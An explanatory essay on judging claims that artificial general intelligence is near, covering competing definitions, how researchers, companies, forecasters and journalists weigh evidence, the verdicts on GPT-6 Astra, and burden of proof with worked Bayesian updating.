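# Judging claims that artificial general intelligence is near: what counts as evidence, and for whom

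## The dispute and the people in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, rather than doing one thing, such as playing chess. It has no agreed definition or test. Hopes for such a machine go back to the 1940s and 1950s, and predictions of its arrival are nearly as old. According to the essay *agi (disambiguation)*, the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg put the term into circulation in 2002, when Goertzel needed a book title and a shared label for people who wanted more than the narrow systems of the day. Goertzel recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that in the 1990s people took anyone who talked about real thinking machines for a nutcase.

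The leading AI companies now treat AGI as their goal, and the argument is about how close they are. Some executives, forecasters and forum writers say a few years, or that it has already happened. Others answer that the evidence does not show it. Ignorance explains only part of this. In a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. (Language models drafted most of that review, and the RAND researchers checked and revised it.)

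### Why the date matters

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Much depends on timelines, most obviously money. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure by 2025, which Sarma and colleagues read as an implicit forecast, though a circular one, since some of the biggest spenders also make the boldest claims. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, calls the spending a trillion-dollar bet that AGI is close, as R&D World reports in *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. How much of the spending depends on AGI is less clear than Marcus suggests, because a model that made office workers much more productive could repay a great deal of investment without matching people at everything.

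The date AGI arrives determines how long governments have to prepare. In planning exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy advice changed dramatically with how they defined AGI and how long they thought they had. Some policies can wait for visible effects. A labour ministry, for example, can watch employment figures and adjust. Security policy can't wait as long, because a dangerous capability may matter as soon as one company has it, well before anyone sells it.

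Safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, treat the date of AGI's arrival as a deadline, and this changes how they work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told the news site Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that someone who expects AGI within two years may see no point in writing papers. Beliefs about timing therefore affect what kind of evidence researchers leave for others to examine.

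### Possible, near, here

People in this dispute often slide between claiming that AGI is possible, that it is near and that it is here. Each claim needs different support.

Few of the people arguing over when AGI will arrive deny that it is possible, which means only that nothing rules it out in principle. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a late-2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is one of the angrier attacks on claims that AGI is imminent. It grants that AGI will probably come if science keeps advancing, but argues that it is nowhere close now.

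The claim that AGI is *near* is a forecast, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, makes it. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he said in December 2025 that AGI could still be five to ten years off, then in October 2026 put it at 2028 or 2029. He does not think it has arrived. In an April interview he listed what was missing: continuous learning from experience, better memory, and reasoning that does not fail on easy problems.

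The claim that AGI is already here is about systems anyone can test, so judging it requires a definition and a test but no forecasting. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made this claim in 2023, arguing that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made it in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition, test or threshold.

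People regularly use evidence about one of these claims to argue about another. A good argument that machines could in principle think as people do does not show when they will. A list of things current models get wrong counts against "here", but it counts against "near" only if there is some reason to expect the failures to last. A sceptic who shows that the newest model falls short of AGI has not rebutted Hassabis, because he agrees that it does.

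Two related terms add to the confusion. *Superintelligence* means AI well beyond human ability, and the *singularity* is a supposed point after which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said the singularity had come. The Week reports in *Have we reached the AI singularity?* that Huang dismissed such talk as made up. Only weeks later, he announced that AGI had arrived. His two statements need not conflict, but a reader who treats the terms as synonyms will think they do.

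### What each group takes for proof

Evidence for a claim is an observation that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Almost everyone accepts this in principle, but people disagree about which observations are reliable enough to use, and each profession has its own habits for deciding. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) calls such a habit an *epistemic norm*, a concrete standard that tells researchers when to accept, share or challenge a claim.

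Academic researchers rely on peer review and replication. In peer review, other specialists read a paper before a journal or conference publishes it, and they can demand changes or reject it. In replication, a separate team repeats the work to see whether they get the same result. AI researchers also rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that every system attempts so that their scores can be compared. These checks are weaker than they sound. Peer review in computer science is slow and unpaid, and Transformer describes overworked reviewers passing the job to ChatGPT. Replication may be rare, at least in some areas. Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers is a tiny sample, and Navaie classified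 them alone. By his calculation, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations.

Company staff are the best informed people in the dispute and the hardest to check, because they can see internal results such as unreleased models, productivity records and what colleagues get done with the tools. Sarma and colleagues note that the most informative data on how far AI already does AI research, such as internal logs of code changes, belong to the companies. Companies also filter what they release. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large group of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and commented mostly on how they would look. A former OpenAI researcher said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Both sources are anonymous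 and have left the company. Transformer also reports that company leaders advertise the dangers of their own products when it suits them, so the filtering need not always favor positive claims.

Independent evaluators distrust impressions and want measurements. They include non-profits such as METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A 2025 METR trial shows why they are wary. Experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are far better now, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason to be careful with testimonials, even sincere ones. The evaluators' independence is also a matter of degree. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the leading AI companies, and it has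 hired from organisations close to the field's main donors.

Forecasters make statements about the future that are definite enough to be judged right or wrong later, usually with a probability attached. Platforms such as Metaculus collect these forecasts from many people and score them. The Forecasting Research Institute, in a reply that appears in the forum post *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, defends the practice as one of the best tools for getting "specific and accountable beliefs" about AI. Forecasts on short, well-specified questions are accountable in this way, and Metaculus is well calibrated on them, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. There is no such record for AGI itself, and Sarma and colleagues see no guarantee that skill at predicting next year's benchmark score carries over to an event without precedent.

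Journalists look for people who will speak under their own names, and for a second source. This mostly establishes that somebody said something, which is useful but easy to mistake for stronger evidence. The Transformer article is a typical example. It names most of its interviewees, withholds one name because of fear of retaliation, and discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the research the article discusses.

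Officials commission reports and convene expert panels, but panels work slowly. The International AI Safety Report, an annual document, came out in January 2025 and needed two interim updates before the end of the year because the systems it described kept changing. Officials are used to acting without proof, though. Defence planners prepare for invasions they think unlikely, and a minister may reasonably act on a claim about AGI even if a journal would be right to reject it.

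People judge claims that artificial general intelligence is near by many different standards, so one group can accept a claim that another rejects. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the whole subject may be in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which practitioners do not agree on what counts as evidence or even on which questions to ask. If so, more data alone may not settle the dispute.

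### How the forums and forecasters came to work as they do

Much of the writing on AGI timelines appears outside these institutions, on blogs and discussion forums. A good deal of it comes from two overlapping communities. Rationalists, who gather on the forum LessWrong, try to reason explicitly and in probabilities. Effective altruists try to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good, and many have concluded that this means reducing risks from AI. *agi (disambiguation)* traces the whole vocabulary of the AI debate, timelines included, to about fifty people in this subculture. That is surely an exaggeration, but the subculture has clearly influenced the debate.

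Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, made the fullest study of how this came about. They treat the people around effective altruism, AI safety and the study of human extinction as one "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine four parts of its work: web forums together with career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another. Their example is an invented student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, chooses a career based on what is written there, takes a job building language models, and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. The student brings the community's assumptions into a company, and others like the student carry them into universities and policy organisations.

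The community built all this separately partly because universities did not want it. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as very fringe. Funding came from outside universities, and Ahmed and colleagues single out 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund paid for many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund disappeared when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on, and Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Some of the institution-building was deliberate. *The case for building more and better epistemic institutions*, a post from within effective altruism, lists the Effective Altruism Forum, Metaculus, conferences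 and surveys as the movement's shared means of producing knowledge, and argues for building more.

Slow publication was another reason. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research compares three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. Krueger once collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

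In the online discussion that grew up in place of the journals, people are expected to set out their reasoning publicly, put a number on it, and let strangers criticize it. The "bubble" post, for example, cited a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that current approaches would lead to AGI. A commenter replied that "unlikely" could still mean a chance above 10%, and that 10% is ample reason to work on the problem. Another objected that people attach very different percentages to the word. Someone else argued that even a real 10% chance would not settle the matter, since the same money might have gone to nuclear disarmament. The thread made it clear, more quickly than a journal article usually would, that the parties mostly accepted the survey but disagreed about what probability it implied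 and how much probability was enough.

The drawback is that nobody has to check anything, and the people who do tend to know each other. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits writers who have earned the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in. Funders, evaluators and company researchers share offices, friends and sometimes homes in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Sarma and colleagues warn that such shared networks and incentives can lead forecasters and companies into the same errors. Agreement on a date among ten people from this community is therefore some evidence, but much weaker than agreement among ten people who reached their views independently.

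Scholars who write about the community tend to be critical of it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes it as insular and objects that AI companies design their published safety policies internally, without democratic deliberation. In the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes the field as sustained by a sense of urgency that it keeps reproducing. Both accounts concern the origins of beliefs about AGI, and a belief can be true even if it comes from an insular group. For someone judging a timeline, the accounts are useful mainly for working out how many independent sources support it.

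### Early December 2026

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 19th-century problem. He had worked out the proof with the company's model Claude. Two days later Musk wrote in a post that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista notes in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) that the post named no model and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, something most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. One reply in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) is that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training first. LeCun objected to the word "superintelligence" and did not address the proof.

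## Pinning down what is being claimed

Musk's post about superintelligence contained nothing a reader could check. To test a claim about AGI, a reader needs to know which system it is about, what tasks the system has to do, which people it has to match, under what conditions, and by what date. People who announce AGI usually leave out most of these details, and people who deny it often do too.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questions OpenAI's phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". She asks which humans the company means, what the systems are smarter at, and what tools and memory they may use. The answers can change whether the claim holds, because a model might write a better contract than the average adult but a worse one than a contract lawyer.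 IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains that test conditions can also mislead in both directions. A test taker can look clever by taking a shortcut, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. A test taker can also look stupid only because the procedure is unfamiliar.

Brockman came closer than most to making a claim that someone could check. R&D World reports that in spring 2026 he put OpenAI at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, and said that within a couple of years AI would manage almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though unevenly. The percentage can't be checked, because he gave no scale for it, but he did name a kind of task and a rough date. A complete version of the claim might be that by the end of April 2028, a model on public sale will complete, without help,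 at least 90% of a sample of office tasks that an outside body drew up in advance. It would have to do them to the standard of the median person in that job, for no more than that person's wages. Brockman might reject these numbers, and a sceptic might want 99%, but they would be arguing about a definite claim that could be settled in May 2028.

### Capability, use and effects

A date for AGI can refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues at RAND separate three stages that forecasters often run together. A *capability* exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. *Deployment* happens when people widely use products with that capability. *Transformation* begins when the technology measurably changes productivity, jobs, security or relations between states.

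The gaps between these stages can be long. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is easier than rebuilding a factory. AI researchers mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast effects. So, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 may both be right. In the large survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

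### What different definitions count

Even people who agree to talk only about capability may be measuring different things. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts definitions of AGI into five main families, based on what would have to be achieved under each.

The loosest definition of AGI is based on *task performance*. A system qualifies if it does as well as people at many or most mental tasks. Defenders argue that if a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid jobs, asking for further proof of generality starts to seem more philosophical than practical. The weakness of this definition is that whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks, even after seeing the results.

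*Economic substitution* is the standard in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that this requires both breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing each step. The standard is attractive because many people care about jobs. Johnson objects that wages, regulation and social preferences determine which work counts as valuable, and that care and ethical judgement tend to be left out. Replacing a worker with a machine also doesn't show that the machine is better at the job, since an employer may choose a worse machine because it is cheap.

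Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* grades systems on a grid of performance and breadth instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Performance runs from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", and autonomy is graded separately. The grid helps because people often confuse generality with high ability. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The paper rated the leading language models of its day "Emerging AGI" and said that no public system had yet reached "Competent".

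In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a *psychometric* definition of AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the best-tested model of human cognition, and covers ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. They adapted tests that psychologists use on people and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with severe weakness in storing long-term memories. A high average would not meet their definition, which requires parity in every domain. The tests may not measure the same abilities in a machine as in a person, since a model could pass a memory test by looking up the answer in a file.

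François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills rather than performance, so a system that does brilliantly at what it has practised has shown little intelligence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines AGI as being able to learn everything that people can learn, with no more practice than they need. The current version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, measures efficiency by counting the moves a system makes in an unfamiliar game, and leaves out the enormous amount of text it read in training. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted AGI before companies took it up, thinks that text should count. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and have read far less.

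Other forecasters define AGI as systems that can automate nearly all AI research, or as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Any of these definitions can be useful, but problems arise when someone meets the standard of one and describes the result in the language of another. Aguilera Briones discusses the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The phrase "well-educated adult" suggests the psychometric standard, which requires a system to perform adequately in all ten domains, but the evidence is only a list of tasks on which AI does better.

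### The verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", a remark from The New Stack reproduced in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). He was more specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it had not happened like that. He cared about whether a system could learn from its users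 and adapt to them, however engineers achieved it. This is a partial definition, with no threshold for deciding when a system qualifies.

Huang did once give a threshold. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. He meant an AI that could create a billion-dollar company, even one that didn't last, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building an Nvidia at zero. On September 6 he posted that AGI had arrived with Astra. Fortune (2026) notes that the post did not mention the billion-dollar company, and quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who said the idea is hypothetical until someone builds such a business with AI. It is also unclear how AGI could arrive in September if it had already been achieved in March. Huang has a commercial interest here, and in the same post he promised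 400,000 more of the processors that Nvidia sells (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). That interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to want a test set by someone else.

The AGI Society, which publishes a journal on the subject, tried to supply the missing tests by assessing Astra against proposals going back to Turing's imitation game of 1950. They included the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine must do jobs that people do for pay. For some tests, including the imitation game, the Society had to use results from earlier GPT models. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the reviewers separated these results from direct tests of Astra, estimates, and abilities for which they found no comparable test. They treated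 untested abilities as unknown rather than as failures, and concluded that the published evidence did not yet show AGI.

It matters which system a claim names. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it, but supporters of Brockman's claim could easily have credited Astra with the whole solution.

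The table sets out how Astra fares under six definitions, on the evidence available in September 2026.

| Definition | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Yes, for anyone who accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough | Everything outside the chosen tasks |
| Economic substitution (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows | Whether it outperforms the people who do most paid work |
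| DeepMind's levels | Undecided. The original "Emerging" rating covers much older models | Astra's rank against people across a broad set of tasks |
| Psychometric profile | Undecided. GPT-5 scored 57% | Astra's own scores in the ten domains, above all long-term memory |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Better than the typical human tester on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize does not claim that it is AGI | Skills of other kinds, and settings without fixed rules and goals |
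| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Yes | How it performs without close supervision |

Forrester, a market research firm, gave the clearest "yes" of any outside organisation. In its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, "competent" is the lowest of four stages and is unrelated to DeepMind's level of the same name. A system at this stage works within a specific domain, under close supervision, on tasks that take days. This is a useful description of a capable assistant, but a system that needs to work in only one domain is hardly general. Forrester had also predicted that this stage would come between 2026 and 2030, so its verdict confirms its own forecast. It acknowledged that Astra's learning did not extend beyond a single session and that Astra collaborated unreliably.

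The percentages support the economic verdict less than they appear to. A score of 72.6% on a test of computer use doesn't show how an office worker would have scored. Applying the charter's definition would require comparing people and the model on the same work in many occupations. ARC Prize made this kind of comparison with about 500 members of the public, so it provides the best evidence in the table, even though it covers a narrow kind of puzzle and the model's score depends heavily on the software around it.

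Someone who accepts every figure in the table can still answer either way. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He was talking about matching *all* human mental abilities, so one such failure would prove him right. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived when machines mastered language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Astra's failure at a task an eight-year-old can do would not count against his view.

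### The exchange in *Nature*

The same disagreement had appeared in *Nature* seven months earlier, in February 2026, when Chen and colleagues argued that current AI already has human-level intelligence. They counted success in the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as evidence for AGI. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied, and published a longer version of their reply online as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

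Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues can declare success only by weakening that definition. This argument has some support. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, which is a lot more than passing tests. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that this understanding stayed broadly stable for many years, which is hard to believe, because Aguilera Briones cites a survey from about two decades ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Even if the meaning had been stable, the oldest definition isn't necessarily the best one.

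Their economic evidence does not support their conclusion. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that automation by AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses its labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. They add that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI. These figures measure deployment and its effects, so they are little help in judging whether a capability exists, just as the slow payoff from electricity did not show that electric motors were bad. Two of the studies they cite on which job tasks AI can do date from 2023, several generations of models ago.

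They are more persuasive on benchmarks, which developers can train for and which are often a poor measure of how a system copes with unfamiliar problems. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 has since resolved part of that objection, because the games are new to the system and come without instructions. The rest of the objection still stands because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and goals.

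The deepest disagreement is over whether behaviour is the right evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that different processes can produce the same output. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen, yet few would credit them with flexible reasoning. Taken far enough, this argument leaves no test that a machine could pass, and no way to say what would change the critics' minds. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger case with an experiment on judging news sources, in which language models often reached the same final ratings as people. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers. But overconfidence is also behaviour, and a test that scored confidence along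 with the final answer would catch it, so the finding is an argument for better tests.

### Whether evidence can settle it

Some writers, including Aguilera Briones, think that more evidence about what machines can do will not by itself settle the argument. He draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described a class of words from politics, art and morality that competent speakers never stop disputing, because the words praise a thing as well as describe it. Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence" behaves much like these words, though he does not claim that it meets all of Gallie's conditions. His best example is from 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model had done but kept arguing about whether it counted.

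The prediction fits the reaction to Astra well, but it applies only to systems between two extremes, as today's models are. Nobody thinks a pocket calculator is AGI, and a machine that did every job better than every person would satisfy nearly all the definitions above. Aguilera Briones also chose and scored the definitions himself, using evidence on models from 2024 and 2025, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would score them the same way.

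Hanna and Bender (2025) are more hostile to the term. In *The Myth of AGI*, they argue that it is vague, that its definitions mostly suit the people trying to build AGI, and that it helps executives attract public money while avoiding accountability. Even Sam Altman recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", which supports the charge of vagueness. The rest of Hanna and Bender's case is about who benefits when people believe in AGI, which is worth knowing but can't show what a given system can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AGI is not a milestone, because no threshold of capability suddenly brings large effects. If they are right, an announcement that AGI has arrived is the wrong signal for governments to wait for.

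People can avoid these problems by replacing "AGI" with a more precise term wherever one will do. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers that would force planners to revise their assumptions, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The leading companies already do something similar in their safety policies, which set rules for particular dangerous abilities without requiring a definition of general intelligence.

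Astra shows that a company can act on a specific capability without first settling whether a model is AGI. While commentators argued about AGI, OpenAI said that Astra was the first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its safety framework, which means that it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself. The company restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users, Business Standard reports.

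Precise substitutes have problems too. OpenAI wrote that threshold and decided when its model had crossed it, so outsiders still have to trust the company or repeat the test. "Half of AI research" is also less precise than it sounds until someone decides whether to count hours, tasks or results. And a narrow trigger can miss what the vague word was meant to capture, because a system might stay just below every threshold on a list and still be able to do most of what people do.

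### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Two companies once had a large financial reason to decide what AGI meant. According to the public accounts that Aguilera Briones relies on, the partnership terms in force from 2019 gave OpenAI the initial decision about whether AGI had arrived. Hanna and Bender mention a leaked agreement in which the companies used a financial test, a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. This test is easier to apply than most definitions of AGI because an accountant could check it. But it measures commercial success, so a narrow product could pass and a generally intelligent system that lost money would fail.

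Microsoft and OpenAI changed the arrangement in October 2025. Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to offering its models to developers through the Azure cloud service, until AGI. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Microsoft had reason to want a panel, since OpenAI could otherwise have ended those exclusive rights by announcing AGI.

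Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and the remaining payments no longer depend on any technological milestone. Brockman could therefore welcome reporters to "the AGI era" in September without setting off a contractual dispute. In their public statements, the companies do not explain why they made the change or whether the expert panel still has a role.

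## Deciding who has to prove what

Two people can agree on what a claim about AGI means and still disagree about which of them has to supply the evidence. That duty is called the burden of proof, and whoever bears it loses the argument if neither side supplies evidence. In a criminal trial, the law places the burden on the prosecution. No such rule exists for arguments about AGI, and each side tends to assume that its own view wins by default.

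### The demand for extraordinary evidence

In January 2026, a Finnish writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the burden of proof lies with people who say AGI is near. The writer called AGI the most extreme progress in AI imaginable and argued that seeing today's progress as a sign of it is therefore an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. The writer complained that people were instead offering stories, home-made forecasting models and evidence about something else.

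Stories such as AI 2027 persuade because each event seems to follow from the last, but another author could give the same opening a different ending. The writer illustrated the problem with models by quoting a local saying that a skilled Excel user can justify any decision. When the city council considers a railway, supporters produce an optimistic budget, opponents produce a pessimistic one, and few residents can find the faults in either. The complaint about mismatched evidence was partly about METR's benchmark of long tasks, which people cite as a measure of AI in general even though it covers a limited range of mostly programming work.

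The writer is right that a story is not evidence, though it can show that a sequence of events is possible. A mismatch between the evidence and the claim is more a matter of degree. Progress in programming is weaker evidence about legal work than about programming, but it is still evidence, because the same models do both.

One commenter asked what would count as evidence, and the writer said studies that survive scrutiny and replication, with or without peer review. The commenter objected that this left out everything between such studies and pseudoscience, including early results with known flaws. The commenter also said that published science is messier than the standard implies, and gave the example of Alzheimer's research that contained doctored images and had attracted massive funding. The writer answered that without a minimum standard, a creationist could offer the complexity of life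 as "limited evidence" for a designer.

We should expect complex living things if evolution is true, so finding them does little to favour a designer. This answers the creationist better than a minimum standard does. We can apply the same test to charts and announcements about AGI by estimating, with numbers, how likely they would be even if AGI were not near.

### Updating with numbers

A *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To combine them, write the prior as odds and multiply:

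odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

A reader who gives AGI by the end of 2030 a 10% chance is giving it odds of 1 to 9. A report that is twice as likely to appear if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't doubles those odds to 2 to 9, which is 2 chances in 11, or about 18%. Five such reports, if independent, double the original odds five times, to 32 to 9, or about 78%.

If all five reports repeat one chart, though, the reader has only one piece of evidence and should stop at 18%. Many real cases fall in between. If the four later writers did a little checking of their own, each worth a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the estimate rises to about 25%.

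Many arguments for short timelines use the same chart, METR's plot of *time horizons*. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In the discussion under *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), a commenter said that other organisations had confirmed METR's exponential trend on very different tasks. A sceptic checked and found that one of them, an Australian safety organisation, had used METR's own method. That organisation's result makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks produced the trend, but a flaw in the method would affect both results.

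In these terms, an extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior. One sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of AGI within ten years at well under 0.05%, or odds longer than 1 to 2,000. Moving from that prior to even odds would take at least eleven independent reports like the ones above. Starting from a prior of 10%, a combined likelihood ratio of 9 would be enough. So extraordinary claims do require extraordinary evidence, but that doesn't show that near-term AGI *is* an extraordinary claim. Someone has to argue for the low prior, and a forecaster asked this sceptic whether 0.05% was itself a subjective guess.

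Confident denials need support too. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, another forum post, is as definite a forecast as any chief executive's. Its reasons include the failure of earlier aggressive predictions and evidence from the stock market that investors do not expect AGI within five years. Those reasons may justify a low probability, but saying there will be no AGI is a much stronger claim.

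Evidence with a likelihood ratio close to 1 should hardly change anyone's mind. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* objects that it opens with the opinions of company heads, who have every motive to give the shortest timeline they can. If a chief executive would announce that AGI is near whether or not it was, the announcement is almost worthless as evidence, even if it is sincere. A change in one executive's forecast may be slightly better evidence, since the executive had the same motive before the change.

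If failing a test is evidence against general intelligence, passing it must also be at least some evidence for it. In 2025, OpenAI's model o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to test reasoning on new problems. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* argued that this was clear evidence against human-level general intelligence, but that a human-level score would not be evidence for it. Those two claims are inconsistent. Suppose a generally intelligent system would pass 95% of the time, and a system without general intelligence half the time. Failing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which is strong evidence against general intelligence, and passing has a ratio of 1.9, which is much weaker evidence for it. The score is long out of date, but people still make the same mistake about newer tests.

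### Which history to start from

Most people get a prior from a *reference class*, a set of past cases that they consider similar. In 2017, a reader in a MetaFilter thread about *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* remarked that AI had been ten years away for longer than they had been alive. Someone who compares today's AI to earlier AI booms, none of which produced AGI, will start with a low prior, while someone who compares it to technologies that have improved steadily for years will start with a higher one.

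The blogger Scott Alexander takes the second approach in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He agrees with critics that every exponential curve eventually flattens, but sees no reason why AI's should flatten now. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI will never reach some worrying level. They should either offer a model of AI progress or default to Lindy's law, under which a process that nobody understands will probably continue for about as long as it already has.

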